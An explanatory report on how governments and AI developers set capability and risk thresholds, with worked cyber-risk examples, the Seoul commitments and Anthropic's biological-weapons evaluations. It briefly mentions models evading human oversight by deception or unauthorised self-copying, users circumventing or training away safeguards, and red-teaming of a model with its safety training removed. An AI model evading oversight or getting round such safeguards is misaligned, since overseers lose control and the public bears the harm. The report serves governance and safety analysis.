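# Setting capability risk thresholds for AI models: measurement, recognition between countries and national risk tolerance

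## What capability thresholds, risk tolerance and recognition mean

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which a developer or a government requires safeguards, restricts the model's release or halts work on it. AI companies began to publish such thresholds in 2023, most often for help with biological weapons, for cyberattacks and for the automation of AI research. The right threshold depends partly on risk tolerance, the level of risk that a company, the public or a government will accept. Because people in many countries use the same models, governments also have to decide how far to practise mutual recognition, which means accepting each other's methods, test results or decisions without repeating the work.

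In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American developer Anthropic, against a simulated corporate network with no active defenders or security monitoring. A complete attack took 32 steps. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that it was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up over earlier ones in a field that was already moving fast.

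Two governments could accept all of this and still decide differently. If one country's hospitals and town councils run old software and nobody watches their networks at night, its officials might restrict the model at once because the test network resembles their own. Officials in a country with well-staffed defences might wait for a test that includes defenders. That disagreement is about how much harm the model would add, and better evidence could narrow it. But two countries with equally weak networks and the same estimate of the damage could also disagree about whether the model's help to their own security teams is worth the danger. Test results can't settle that, because how much added harm to accept is a political choice.

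### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A compute threshold is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order, since revoked, used 10^26 (Centre for Future Generations, *AI risk thresholds*). Compute is easy to count, and outsiders can verify it without testing the model. But it indicates danger only because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. The *Issue Brief* on thresholds from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, notes that better algorithms now yield risky models from less compute. A regulator who looks at compute alone will overlook some small dangerous models and spend time on large harmless ones. The Forum recommends using compute only as a first filter. Experts who answered the *Survey on thresholds for advanced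 AI systems* (2025) disagreed about how useful compute limits are, and some thought companies could game them, but they widely agreed that nobody should judge a model's risk by compute alone.

A risk threshold is a limit stated directly as likelihood and severity of harm. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration allows no more than a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that would prevent a safe landing. An equivalent for AI might be that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point (an invented figure). Such a limit directly addresses what people care about, but it is hard to tell whether a model is under it. Aircraft makers have decades of failure data, whereas AI developers have few past incidents and sell a general-purpose product whose uses they cannot list in advance.

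The UK institute and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asked experts about the comparison with aviation at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the organisers' report, says some of them replied that the nuclear industry was also young when people there began to discuss numerical limits. Their reply supports the view that a society can choose a limit before it has the data, but it is less help to an official who must then decide whether a particular model exceeds that limit. The participants also warned that a precise probability can hide the value judgement it contains.

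Capability thresholds are a compromise, and developers use them more than any other kind. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found them in nine of the twelve company policies it compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI, for example, has two levels. A model reaches High when its abilities significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI then requires safeguards before deployment. It reaches Critical when it presents a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Evaluators can already test for such abilities, but they cannot easily measure the probability of a catastrophe.

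The weakness of capability thresholds is that capability is only part of risk. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 12 chosen technology companies and about 40 other organisations, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. If Anthropic had released the same model to everyone, the danger would have been much greater, even though the model's score on the simulated network would have been identical.

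Meta chose a variant that accounts for some of this context. Its threshold depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario that ends in catastrophe. Its lower levels depend on uplift, meaning how much more likely a person is to complete a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. An unchanged model could therefore drop below Meta's threshold because a rival had released an equally capable one.

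The term "capability threshold" has no settled meaning either. The organisers of the Paris workshop used it to include the required safeguards, but noted that others use it only for the level of ability and treat the safeguards as a separate response. Anyone comparing two countries should check which meaning each one uses, since both could name the same ability and attach quite different duties to it.

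### From risk tolerance to a decision

A government or company that wanted to justify a threshold from the ground up would work through five steps:

1. **Risk tolerance.** It decides how much added harm it will accept, and how likely that harm may be.
2. **Risk model.** Analysts set out step by step how a model's ability could lead to the harm, with a probability or quantity at each step: how many groups would try an attack, how many would succeed with and without the model, and what a success would cost.
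3. **Capability threshold.** They work back from the tolerated harm to the level of ability at which the risk model would exceed it.
4. **Test score.** Evaluators choose tasks that stand in for that ability, fix the score that counts as reaching it, and run the model.
5. **Decision.** Officials or managers allow the model, require safeguards, restrict its release or stop its development.

The 3 successes in 10 on the simulated network belong to the fourth step, and even there the figure is uncertain. If the attempts were independent, a 95% confidence interval around that 30% runs from roughly 7% to 65%. The rate also depends on elicitation (how hard testers work to bring out the most a model can do) and on the harness (the software that gives the model its tools, memory and repeated attempts). More runs would narrow the interval, but they would not show how the model performs against defenders,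 which the simulated network lacked. For the risk model, somebody has to estimate how often a success on an undefended network would carry over to a defended one. Even with a perfect estimate, somebody would still have to choose how much harm to tolerate.

In practice, many developers start at the third step by describing a worrying ability, and do not state the risk tolerance behind it. The Paris participants found it hard to translate between risk and capability, and thought that uncertainty about risk modelling was one reason companies set their thresholds so differently. A foreign government that cannot see the tolerance or the risk model cannot tell whether it disagrees with the developer about facts or about values.

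### Recognising a method, a result or a decision

Recognition of a method means that two governments agree to test with the same tasks, harness, number of attempts and scoring. Each government needs to believe that the test measures the ability in question and that its partner has described the procedure completely, but it can check both by running the test itself. Ten countries and the EU committed to something close to this in May 2024. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian Government, includes a statement of intent in which leaders agreed to make their technical methods more compatible. They mentioned exchanging or jointly creating evaluations, data sets and criteria, and they hoped for an international network to carry on the work.

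Accepting a foreign test result takes more trust. The government relying on it has to assume that the foreign testers were competent, had the version of the model that the public would get, tested it thoroughly enough and reported what they found without pressure from the developer or their own ministers. In April 2026, many European authorities had little alternative to relying on foreign results. Of eight national cybersecurity agencies whose officials spoke to Politico, only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic about Mythos, and it had not been able to test the model. The British institute had tested Mythos, and the UK's AI minister said the findings had already been acted on.

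Testers can produce such results only while they have access to the models, and that access may depend on the government of the country where the developer is based. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports in September 2026 that the British institute would not get new models from the two American companies. The Trump administration had asked developers not to share new models with the institute before release. It had reversed that request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). During those weeks, any country that had planned to rely on British pre-release tests would also have depended on the US government's decisions.

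Recognizing another country's decision is the most extensive form of recognition. CFG proposed that countries adopt adequacy decisions. If a country with adequate AI legislation declared a model low-risk, the model could then enter another country's market without further procedures. This would spare developers a great deal of duplicate work, but the importing government would be accepting its partner's risk tolerance as well as its scientific assessment. It would also be assuming that local conditions were similar enough for the decision to apply in both countries, and in the case of the undefended network they might not be.

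A restriction can also take effect across borders, whether or not other countries agree to it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to switch the models off for every customer to comply. The US government and the UK institute had both helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but the US government issued the order under its own authority. Anthropic understood the order to rest on a newly found way around the safeguards. It objected that other public models could find the same minor software flaws, which is an argument about marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a stated baseline. The government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, so outsiders could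 check little of its side of the argument. The US Commerce Department later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

### What companies and governments promised at Seoul

Governments took up the subject of thresholds at the AI summit that South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. The summit produced a set of promises by companies and a separate statement by ministers.

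Sixteen organisations made voluntary promises in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AGORA archives as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine were American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI). The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit in France. A safety framework is a developer's policy on severe risks, including its thresholds and the safeguards they trigger.

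The wording on thresholds was fairly specific. The companies would set out the points at which severe risks from a model, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". They would assess whether a model had passed those points and monitor how close it was. They would take input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", explain how they chose the thresholds, and give examples of situations that would pose intolerable risk. If no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold, they would not develop or deploy the model. They could define a threshold by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, provided that someone could assess whether a model had crossed it.

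A day later, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without appropriate mitigations, and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. Their "ambition" was to have proposals ready before the French summit. In particular, they described the danger of a model that meaningfully helps non-state actors develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, and of a model that evades human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

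Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, explained the difference between the two texts in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. She said companies would set thresholds of risk beyond which they would not release their models, while countries would collaborate on thresholds "where risks become severe". The same press release says countries agreed to develop "shared risk thresholds". The ministers' own wording was weaker: they planned to collaborate on identifying thresholds, but did not commit every country to adopting the same ones.

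Neither group gave any figures. The companies did not define "intolerable", and the ministers did not state how many deaths or how much economic damage would make a risk "severe", how likely the harm had to be, or what baseline to measure it against. Neither group settled who would decide if a company and its home government disagreed about a threshold, or what a government would do after a model crossed one. China took part in the summit but did not sign the ministerial statement, although the Chinese company Zhipu.ai signed the company commitments.

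The companies have kept their promises unevenly. Four more joined after the summit, and by December 2025 METR listed twelve published frameworks. Ten came from the original sixteen signatories. The other six signatories were not on METR's list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Companies have done worse at explaining how they chose their thresholds than at publishing them. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, reviewed the frameworks in its *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). It found that OpenAI had not included how it defined its thresholds, and that Google DeepMind referred to "ongoing analysis" without giving the details.

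Governments have moved more slowly. The ministers had hoped to have proposals by the Paris summit, but the workshop organisers there still listed what to do when a model crosses a threshold as an open question. In September 2026, leaders and ministers of 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would convene states when AI capabilities cross "agreed-upon thresholds", though governments have yet to agree on any. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India among the countries that did not sign. All of them except China had signed the ministerial statement in Seoul.

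## From a tolerated level of harm to a test score

At Seoul, companies and ministers promised thresholds without quantifying the harm they would tolerate. Later in 2024, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, proposed in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a company first state this limit as a risk threshold. (The organisers' report on the Paris workshop has the same title.) The company would use the risk threshold to help set its capability thresholds, then make most of its decisions by checking models against the capability thresholds.

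Tests of ability are much less uncertain than estimates of risk, but a test score can't be used to judge public safety until someone connects it to harm. Stating limits in a common unit, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage, also lets a company hold cyber risk and biological risk to the same standard. If it instead picks a worrying ability in each field, it may tolerate far more harm in one than in the other without noticing.

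It also matters that the company writes the limit down in advance, because once it has paid for a training run, its managers have a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk they find is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues admit that a fixed limit creates a new temptation to produce a low estimate of the risk. They suggest using outside assessors and splitting the estimate into parts. One person might judge how much a model helps with acquiring a pathogen and another how much it helps with releasing it, so that neither can easily manipulate the overall estimate.

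They don't want the risk threshold to settle a decision by itself. Exceeding it might oblige a company to tell its board or a regulator, or to run further tests. A company could even keep a capability threshold unchanged when the risk estimates suggested lowering it, if the capability brought large benefits or the estimates looked unreliable. This is a reasonable allowance for bad data, but it commits a company to very little if the company also chooses its own limit and makes its own estimates.

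### Who may set the limit

Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds now, but regard regulators as the most legitimate people to set them. A company earns the revenue from its model while other people bear much of the risk, so it has a weak incentive to choose the limit society would choose.

Regulators in older industries routinely set tolerated levels of risk. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In many industries, operators whose risk falls between two such limits must keep reducing it until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

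Regulators' limits on the yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. The looser figure comes from British rules on transporting dangerous substances and the stricter one from Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels, so national attitudes can explain only part of the gap. Most regulators appear to have copied their limits from another industry or country, and few seem to have set them by systematically comparing costs and benefits.

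Some regulators also treat one large disaster as worse than several small ones with the same total death toll. The Dutch nuclear rule allows an accident with 10 deaths a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year, but allows one with 100 deaths only 1 in 10 million, which is a hundred times lower. A limit based only on expected deaths would be 1 in a million for the larger accident.

AI makes it harder to decide what area a limit on harm should cover. American nuclear regulators count people within 1 mile of a plant for the risk to individuals and within 50 miles for the risk to society. Koessler and colleagues think a limit for AI may need to cover the whole world, since companies sell their models globally and a cyberattack can hit any connected system. But they argue on grounds of legitimacy that regulators should set the limit, and a national regulator is accountable only to its own public. If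 it set a worldwide limit, it would affect the safety of people who had no say in the decision.

### The calculation from start to finish

An invented example shows how a tolerance becomes a score. Suppose that 1,000 criminal groups each attack one company a year, that 2% of the attacks succeed, and that a success costs the victim $50 million. That makes 20 successes and an expected loss of $1 billion a year:

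1,000 × 0.02 × $50 million = $1 billion

The government decides that it will tolerate $200 million a year in added expected loss from a new AI model. At $50 million per successful attack, that allows four more a year, or 24 in total. So before anyone has tested a model, the government knows that the success rate may rise by 0.4 percentage points, from 2% to 2.4%.

The government then asks experts how much the success rate would rise if attackers had a model that reached a given score on a set of hacking tasks. They agree on these central estimates:

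| Test score | Rise in success rate | Successful attacks per year | Added expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.2 points | 22 | $100 million |
| 60% | 0.4 points | 24 | $200 million |
| 80% | 1.0 point | 30 | $500 million |

The capability threshold is a score of 60%, where the estimated harm equals the tolerated level. Each extra point on the test adds $5 million in expected loss between 40% and 60%, and $15 million between 60% and 80%, so a mistake about a strong model costs more than the same mistake about a weak one.

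But 0.4 points is only the experts' middle estimate, and the true rise could be larger. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) note in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that a developer can compare the limit with either the average estimate of a model's help or the upper end of the confidence interval. If the experts' upper estimate reaches 0.4 points at a score of only 50%, a government that goes by the upper estimate must set the threshold at 50%.

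Linear interpolation between the first two rows of the table gives a central estimate of 0.3 points, or $150 million, at a score of 50%. The more cautious government therefore gives up some use of a model whose most likely harm is within its tolerance, to protect itself in case the experts are wrong. This is also a value judgement, separate from the choice of a $200 million tolerance. Two officials could agree on the tolerance and every number in the table but still disagree about whether the threshold should be 50% or 60%.

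### Pairing a score with a safeguard

Models that score above a 60% threshold can still be allowed if their safeguards are strong enough. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI (2025), pairs each level of danger with a level of protection, using rules of the form "if the model reaches this score, the safeguards must reach that level". It borrows its terms from risk management. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for risk, such as a test score, and a key control indicator is a measurable proxy for how well the safeguards work.

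In the example, a model that scores 80% would add ten successful attacks a year if the developer released it without safeguards. The tolerance allows four, so the developer may release the model if its safeguards prevent at least six of the ten. The pair is therefore a score of 80% and safeguards that are 60% effective. Fixing any two of the tolerance, the score and the safeguards determines the third. If the developer can't make the safeguards effective enough, Campos and colleagues hold that it should stop development until it can. They add that few safeguards exist against the gravest risks, so in practice a developer often has to take the safeguards as given and limit the model's ability.

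Measuring protection is at least as hard as measuring ability. A developer can count how many times a month users get past the model's refusals, or grade the model's security against theft, but someone still has to estimate from those figures what share of attacks is prevented. Many safeguards are also recent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that some have no sustained record of use in real conditions, unlike the controls in older industries.

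In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a public set of cybersecurity tasks, must reach a particular grade of protection against theft to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. They say that links of this kind remain hard to establish with current methods. If a developer can't put a number on severity, they would let it describe a scenario and limit only the probability, for instance by capping at 10% the yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

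They also treat the tolerance as a budget. A developer that wanted its model to be good at programming could allot more of the budget to cyber risk and less to other risks. This works well when all the harms are measured in dollars, but it is much less clear how to handle deaths, lost privacy and discrimination. Ziosi and colleagues also list as an unsolved problem whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

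### Asking experts for the missing numbers

The table's weakest column is the one that links a score to a rise in successful attacks. Records of past incidents don't contain this link, so experts have to estimate it. Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The organisers could ask which hacking tasks a model would need to complete before it raised a criminal group's odds of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by 10 percentage points. Those tasks would then become the test. Its scores would be tied to a real-world risk from the start, while most benchmarks are linked to real-world effects only after they are built, if at all.

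Malcolm Murray and colleagues took the opposite direction in 2025 and started from tests that already existed. As Ziosi and colleagues describe the method, the analysts:

- choose a few representative attack scenarios;
- break each one into a sequence of events, with a number attached to each event;
- estimate what those numbers would be without AI;
- find benchmarks that can stand in for the model's effect on them, and estimate the new values;
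- combine the separate estimates statistically into an overall figure for the risk.

Researchers have applied the method to nine models of cyber risk. Ziosi and colleagues sketch a simple risk model in which moderately skilled groups use AI to collect the email addresses of small businesses, write ransomware and compose convincing messages. AI reduces the time and expertise needed at each step, which can raise both the number of attacks and the share that succeed. Rodriguez and colleagues measured this saving more directly by identifying the bottlenecks in typical attacks and estimating how much AI reduces the attacker's costs at each one.

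This work takes the method well beyond a proposal, at least for cyberattacks. But completing the calculation isn't evidence that the answer is right, and the invented example shows how hard the answer would be to check.

### Testing the estimate

If each attack succeeds or fails independently, the yearly number of successes, which averages 20, has a standard deviation of about 4.4 from chance alone. A model that used up the whole tolerance would add four successes a year. Even if officials knew the original 2% success rate exactly and nothing else changed, they would need five or six years of records to distinguish the extra successes clearly from chance. By then the model would be long obsolete. The experts who drew up the table would have had no feedback on how well they had done, and nobody could say with confidence that the threshold had been in the wrong place.

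There may be no record at all for rarer and larger disasters. Koessler and colleagues observe that the information that does exist is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold intelligence on attackers and on weaknesses in national defences. Neither could fill in the table well alone. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm, which are more common than catastrophes and would allow at least some checking.

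Experts will also disagree, and the way analysts combine their answers can change the threshold. Suppose five experts estimate the rise at a score of 60% as 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.0 points. The average is 0.4, which is the tolerated rise, so the threshold is 60%. The median is 0.3, so a model with that score would still have a quarter of its tolerance left. The average is higher because of the expert who answered 1.0. It is the better summary if she knows something about how criminals work that the others don't, but the median is better if she has misunderstood the test. Publishing the five answers with the reasons for them would be much more useful than publishing only the 60% threshold, because readers could then see this disagreement.

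Omitting scenarios can cause a larger error than either problem. The example assumes that the number of groups stays at 1,000, but a model that makes attacks easier could attract newcomers. If 200 more groups began attempting attacks and succeeded at the same rate as the existing ones, they would add four successes. The resulting $200 million in losses would use up the entire tolerance with no rise in the success rate. If the new model also raised the rate to 2.4%, it would be exactly at the threshold, but there would be about 29 successes and the added loss would be $440 million, more than twice the limit.

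Koessler and colleagues concede that a complete risk model is extremely difficult to build for a general-purpose technology, so they would start with a few important scenarios. A limit that covers only those scenarios has to be lower than the limit for total harm. American rules for rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million, roughly their sum. Similarly, if a government tolerates $200 million of added harm from AI's contribution to cybercrime but models only half of the ways AI could contribute, the limit for that half should be below $200 million. The period also matters, because a limit on harm within 12 months would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

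The score itself can be too low, because testers may give the model fewer attempts or worse tools than its users will have a year later. A model that scores 45% in the laboratory but 60% when criminals keep trying has crossed the threshold without anyone recording it. Newcomers to crime and better tools both push the true harm above the estimate, which is a reason to prefer a threshold of 50% to one of 60%, although experts could well overestimate the danger.

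### Baselines that rise with every release

The $200 million in the example is an increase over a world in which 2% of attacks succeed. Koessler and colleagues agree that marginal risk is usually the right measure when AI worsens an existing problem. They insist on measuring it in absolute terms, because the same percentage rise means many more deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks. But they leave open whether the baseline should be a world without current AI, one that includes competitors' models, or one that also includes the company's own earlier models.

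The answer makes a large difference over time. Suppose a rule allows each new model to add $200 million to the expected loss at the time of its release. The first model raises the success rate to 2.4%, and the second developer takes 2.4% as its starting point. After five releases, the rate is 4% and the expected loss has doubled to $2 billion, even though every developer has complied. If the rule had instead allowed each model to increase the loss by 20%, it would have reached almost $2.5 billion.

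Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic and report that developers use inconsistent baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own last model or a rival's. Meta's "uniquely enable" threshold is especially vulnerable to this drift. Koessler and colleagues also worry that if companies may include the models they expect from competitors in the baseline, each can justify behaving recklessly by saying that the others will.

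Still, the argument for a moving baseline has some merit. If criminals already have a free model that does the same job, restricting one more may protect nobody, and a ban would take it away from legitimate users. Anthropic made this kind of argument when it objected to the order against Fable 5. Raman and colleagues accept comparisons with existing tools but don't consider them a sufficient defence, and they are strictest about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company can withdraw a model it hosts but not copies that people have downloaded, so each open-weight release would permanently raise the baseline for the next.

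A government could keep the original 2% as a fixed baseline and cap the total increase from all models together. That would stop the drift, but it would be unfair to later developers, because the first model to reach 60% would use up the whole allowance. European transport regulators have applied a stricter rule, under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art, so the baseline can't rise. For AI, this rule would allow no increase in risk, which few governments would want for a technology with large benefits.

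### The Berkeley recommendations

Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, think the estimates are poor but that governments and companies should set thresholds anyway. They ask for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety, mainly by having developers treat a "substantial" increase in risk as the limit instead of waiting for a severe one. For open-weight models, they suggest a limit well below the level of a human expert, perhaps halfway to it.

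They also want some thresholds to ignore safeguards, because users can get round nearly all of them or remove them by further training. Here they disagree with Campos and colleagues. In the example, a model that scores 80% would be acceptable under the paired rule if its safeguards stopped 60% of the added attacks. Under a threshold that ignored safeguards, the same model would be unacceptable however good its safeguards were. The better rule probably depends on who controls the model. A developer can watch for misuse and repair failed safeguards while it hosts the model itself, but not once it has published the weights.

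For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches their threshold when it is substantially more useful to a malicious user than the internet, the scientific literature and technical manuals. Trials with human volunteers can partly measure this. They would set this threshold at a lower level of capability than the one for cyberattacks, because a software patch is faster and cheaper than a new physical defence.

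Raman and colleagues hold that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, although regulators should weigh benefits against lesser risks. Koessler and colleagues think that whoever defines a limit should always take benefits into account, even if nobody reconsiders them when applying it. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because a person who decides which risks are intolerable has usually thought about what society would gain by taking them.

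The drawback of the Berkeley approach is that it specifies which way a developer should err but not by how much. Raman and colleagues define "substantial" as greater than detectable, so the threshold could still be set at most points on the scale. They say that not every increase a large enough study could detect should cross the threshold, because that would punish developers for careful measurement. If the confidence interval overlaps the threshold, they recommend a larger sample before anyone concludes that the risk is tolerable.

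They agree that industry can't set the tolerance alone, because damage to infrastructure that a rich country could recover from might be catastrophic for a poorer one. This difference also matters for recognition between countries.

### What the surveyed experts wanted

The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, which Schuett also led, gives some idea of how widely experts share these views. In September and October 2024 the researchers invited 379 people, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part. The participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

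| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies should examine a system further before deployment if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 |
| Thresholds should be enforceable | 1.46 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |
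| Companies alone should set thresholds now, and governments later | −1.03 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The respondents plainly distrusted companies as sole judges, and they rejected leaving the job to companies for the time being almost as firmly. But they didn't want governments to act alone either. Their emphasis differs from that of Koessler and colleagues, who call regulators the most legitimate, and Campos and colleagues, who would give regulators the responsibility through a democratic process. The positions are compatible if a government makes the final choice after hearing from others.

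Respondents were much less enthusiastic about numerical thresholds. When asked whether thresholds should be figures or ranges of figures, 32% neither agreed nor disagreed, the highest neutral share in the survey. Respondents generally agreed that thresholds need a justification but had no common view of what it should be. The results deserve some caution because nearly a third of those who gave their location lived in the United States, and the researchers acknowledge that a questionnaire about how to set thresholds may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

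The survey asked whether developers should base capability thresholds on risk thresholds. Respondents from outside the private sector tended to agree, with an average of 0.70, while those from the private sector were almost exactly neutral, at −0.08. Private-sector respondents were also less inclined to think that the limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set (0.67 against 1.46). About 25 of the people who finished the survey worked in the private sector, so the figures are rough, but they fit the behavior of most developers, who trust the tests more than other people do and are reluctant to rely on estimates of risk.

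### Whether capability thresholds avoid the guesswork

There are good reasons for that reluctance. Two laboratories can reproduce a score, whereas almost everything else in the example is judgement. One participant in a public consultation that ran alongside the survey complained that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". A written figure can also mislead, because a minister who hears "$200 million" may not ask how anyone arrived at it. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores may compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision.

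The reply is that a company can't choose a capability threshold without implicitly making the same estimate. Campos and colleagues write that developers set their risk tolerance implicitly, through the safeguards they choose, and that most outsiders can't tell what that tolerance is. Raman and colleagues make the same point about capability tests. Suppose a developer in the example picks a threshold of 70% because it sounds prudent. By the experts' figures, interpolated linearly between the last two rows, it has accepted a rise of 0.7 points and $350 million a year in added losses to victims, perhaps without ever considering those numbers.

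The reply is convincing about what a threshold contains, but it doesn't make the estimate more accurate. Koessler and colleagues have the most workable answer, which is to keep the score as the trigger and use the estimate to choose and revise that score. An explicit estimate can even help a developer avoid a threshold that is too strict. Koessler and colleagues found that companies tended to ask whether an ability could cause large-scale harm but neglect how likely that harm was. The resulting threshold can be too strict when, for instance, attackers have no access to the model.

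Publishing the estimate matters most to people outside the company. A foreign government that sees only "60%" can only accept or reject it. If it can also see the 1,000 groups, the $50 million and the five experts' answers, it can replace the figures that don't fit its own country, apply its own tolerance and work out its own threshold.

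## Biological weapons: deciding whether a model gives real help

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the safety framework the company has used since July, sets its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons by describing two worrying abilities. The descriptions contain no figures like those in the invented cyber example, so Anthropic's staff judge whether a model has either ability.

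A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a known weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

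Anthropic defines CB-2 more exactly in footnotes. The team in question has millions of dollars and the support of people with recent PhDs from leading universities, but without the model it would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world. The comparison is with a team that has, for example, only the best AI models of 2023, so the baseline doesn't rise with each release. CB-1 has no such footnotes, and Anthropic doesn't define how much help is "significant".

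### Question sets, expert panels and uplift trials

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 gives the evidence behind the company's June 2026 decision. The two are versions of the same model. Fable 5 is for the general public and has filters that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant filters lifted and is available only to vetted partners.

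Question sets are the easiest evidence to reproduce. Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on a set of virology questions that include images, while experts averaged 0.221 on the same test. Anthropic also gave the model two longer tasks that required planning a complex piece of virology from beginning to end, and treated any score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos 5 scored 0.91 on one and 0.77 on the other. Two older models had scored 0.81 and 0.82 on the task where it scored 0.77. Anthropic attributed the lower score to shorter answers, which skipped small steps that the marking scheme rewards, rather than to lower ability. This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, a firm cutoff at 0.80 would have separated these models partly by how much they wrote.

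In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get as much dangerous help out of a model as they can, then rate it on a fixed scale. Anthropic gave them an earlier version of Mythos 5 with its safety training removed. Two biologists rated it as equal to or better than a knowledgeable specialist. But reviewers complained of invented citations and over-optimistic plans, and found that its protocols stayed superficial until an expert improved them. In the chemistry tests, the model could do more when the user had more expertise. An expert's high rating is therefore weak evidence of how much the model would help a beginner.

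Uplift trials address this by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. Anthropic's trials were small, and the participants produced plans on paper. In the chemical trial, seven chemists with PhDs used the model and three had only the internet. In the biological trial, five teams each consisted of a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced AI user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan.

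The strongest sign of CB-2 ability came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an AI expert, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams did better than all the specialist teams. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

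Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. It may have, but there were only six teams. If the two kinds of team were equally good, non-specialists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. Every team also had the model, so the exercise can't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

### The decisions on CB-2

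Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1. It decided the model had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers and materially increase an expert team's chances of developing a new weapon.

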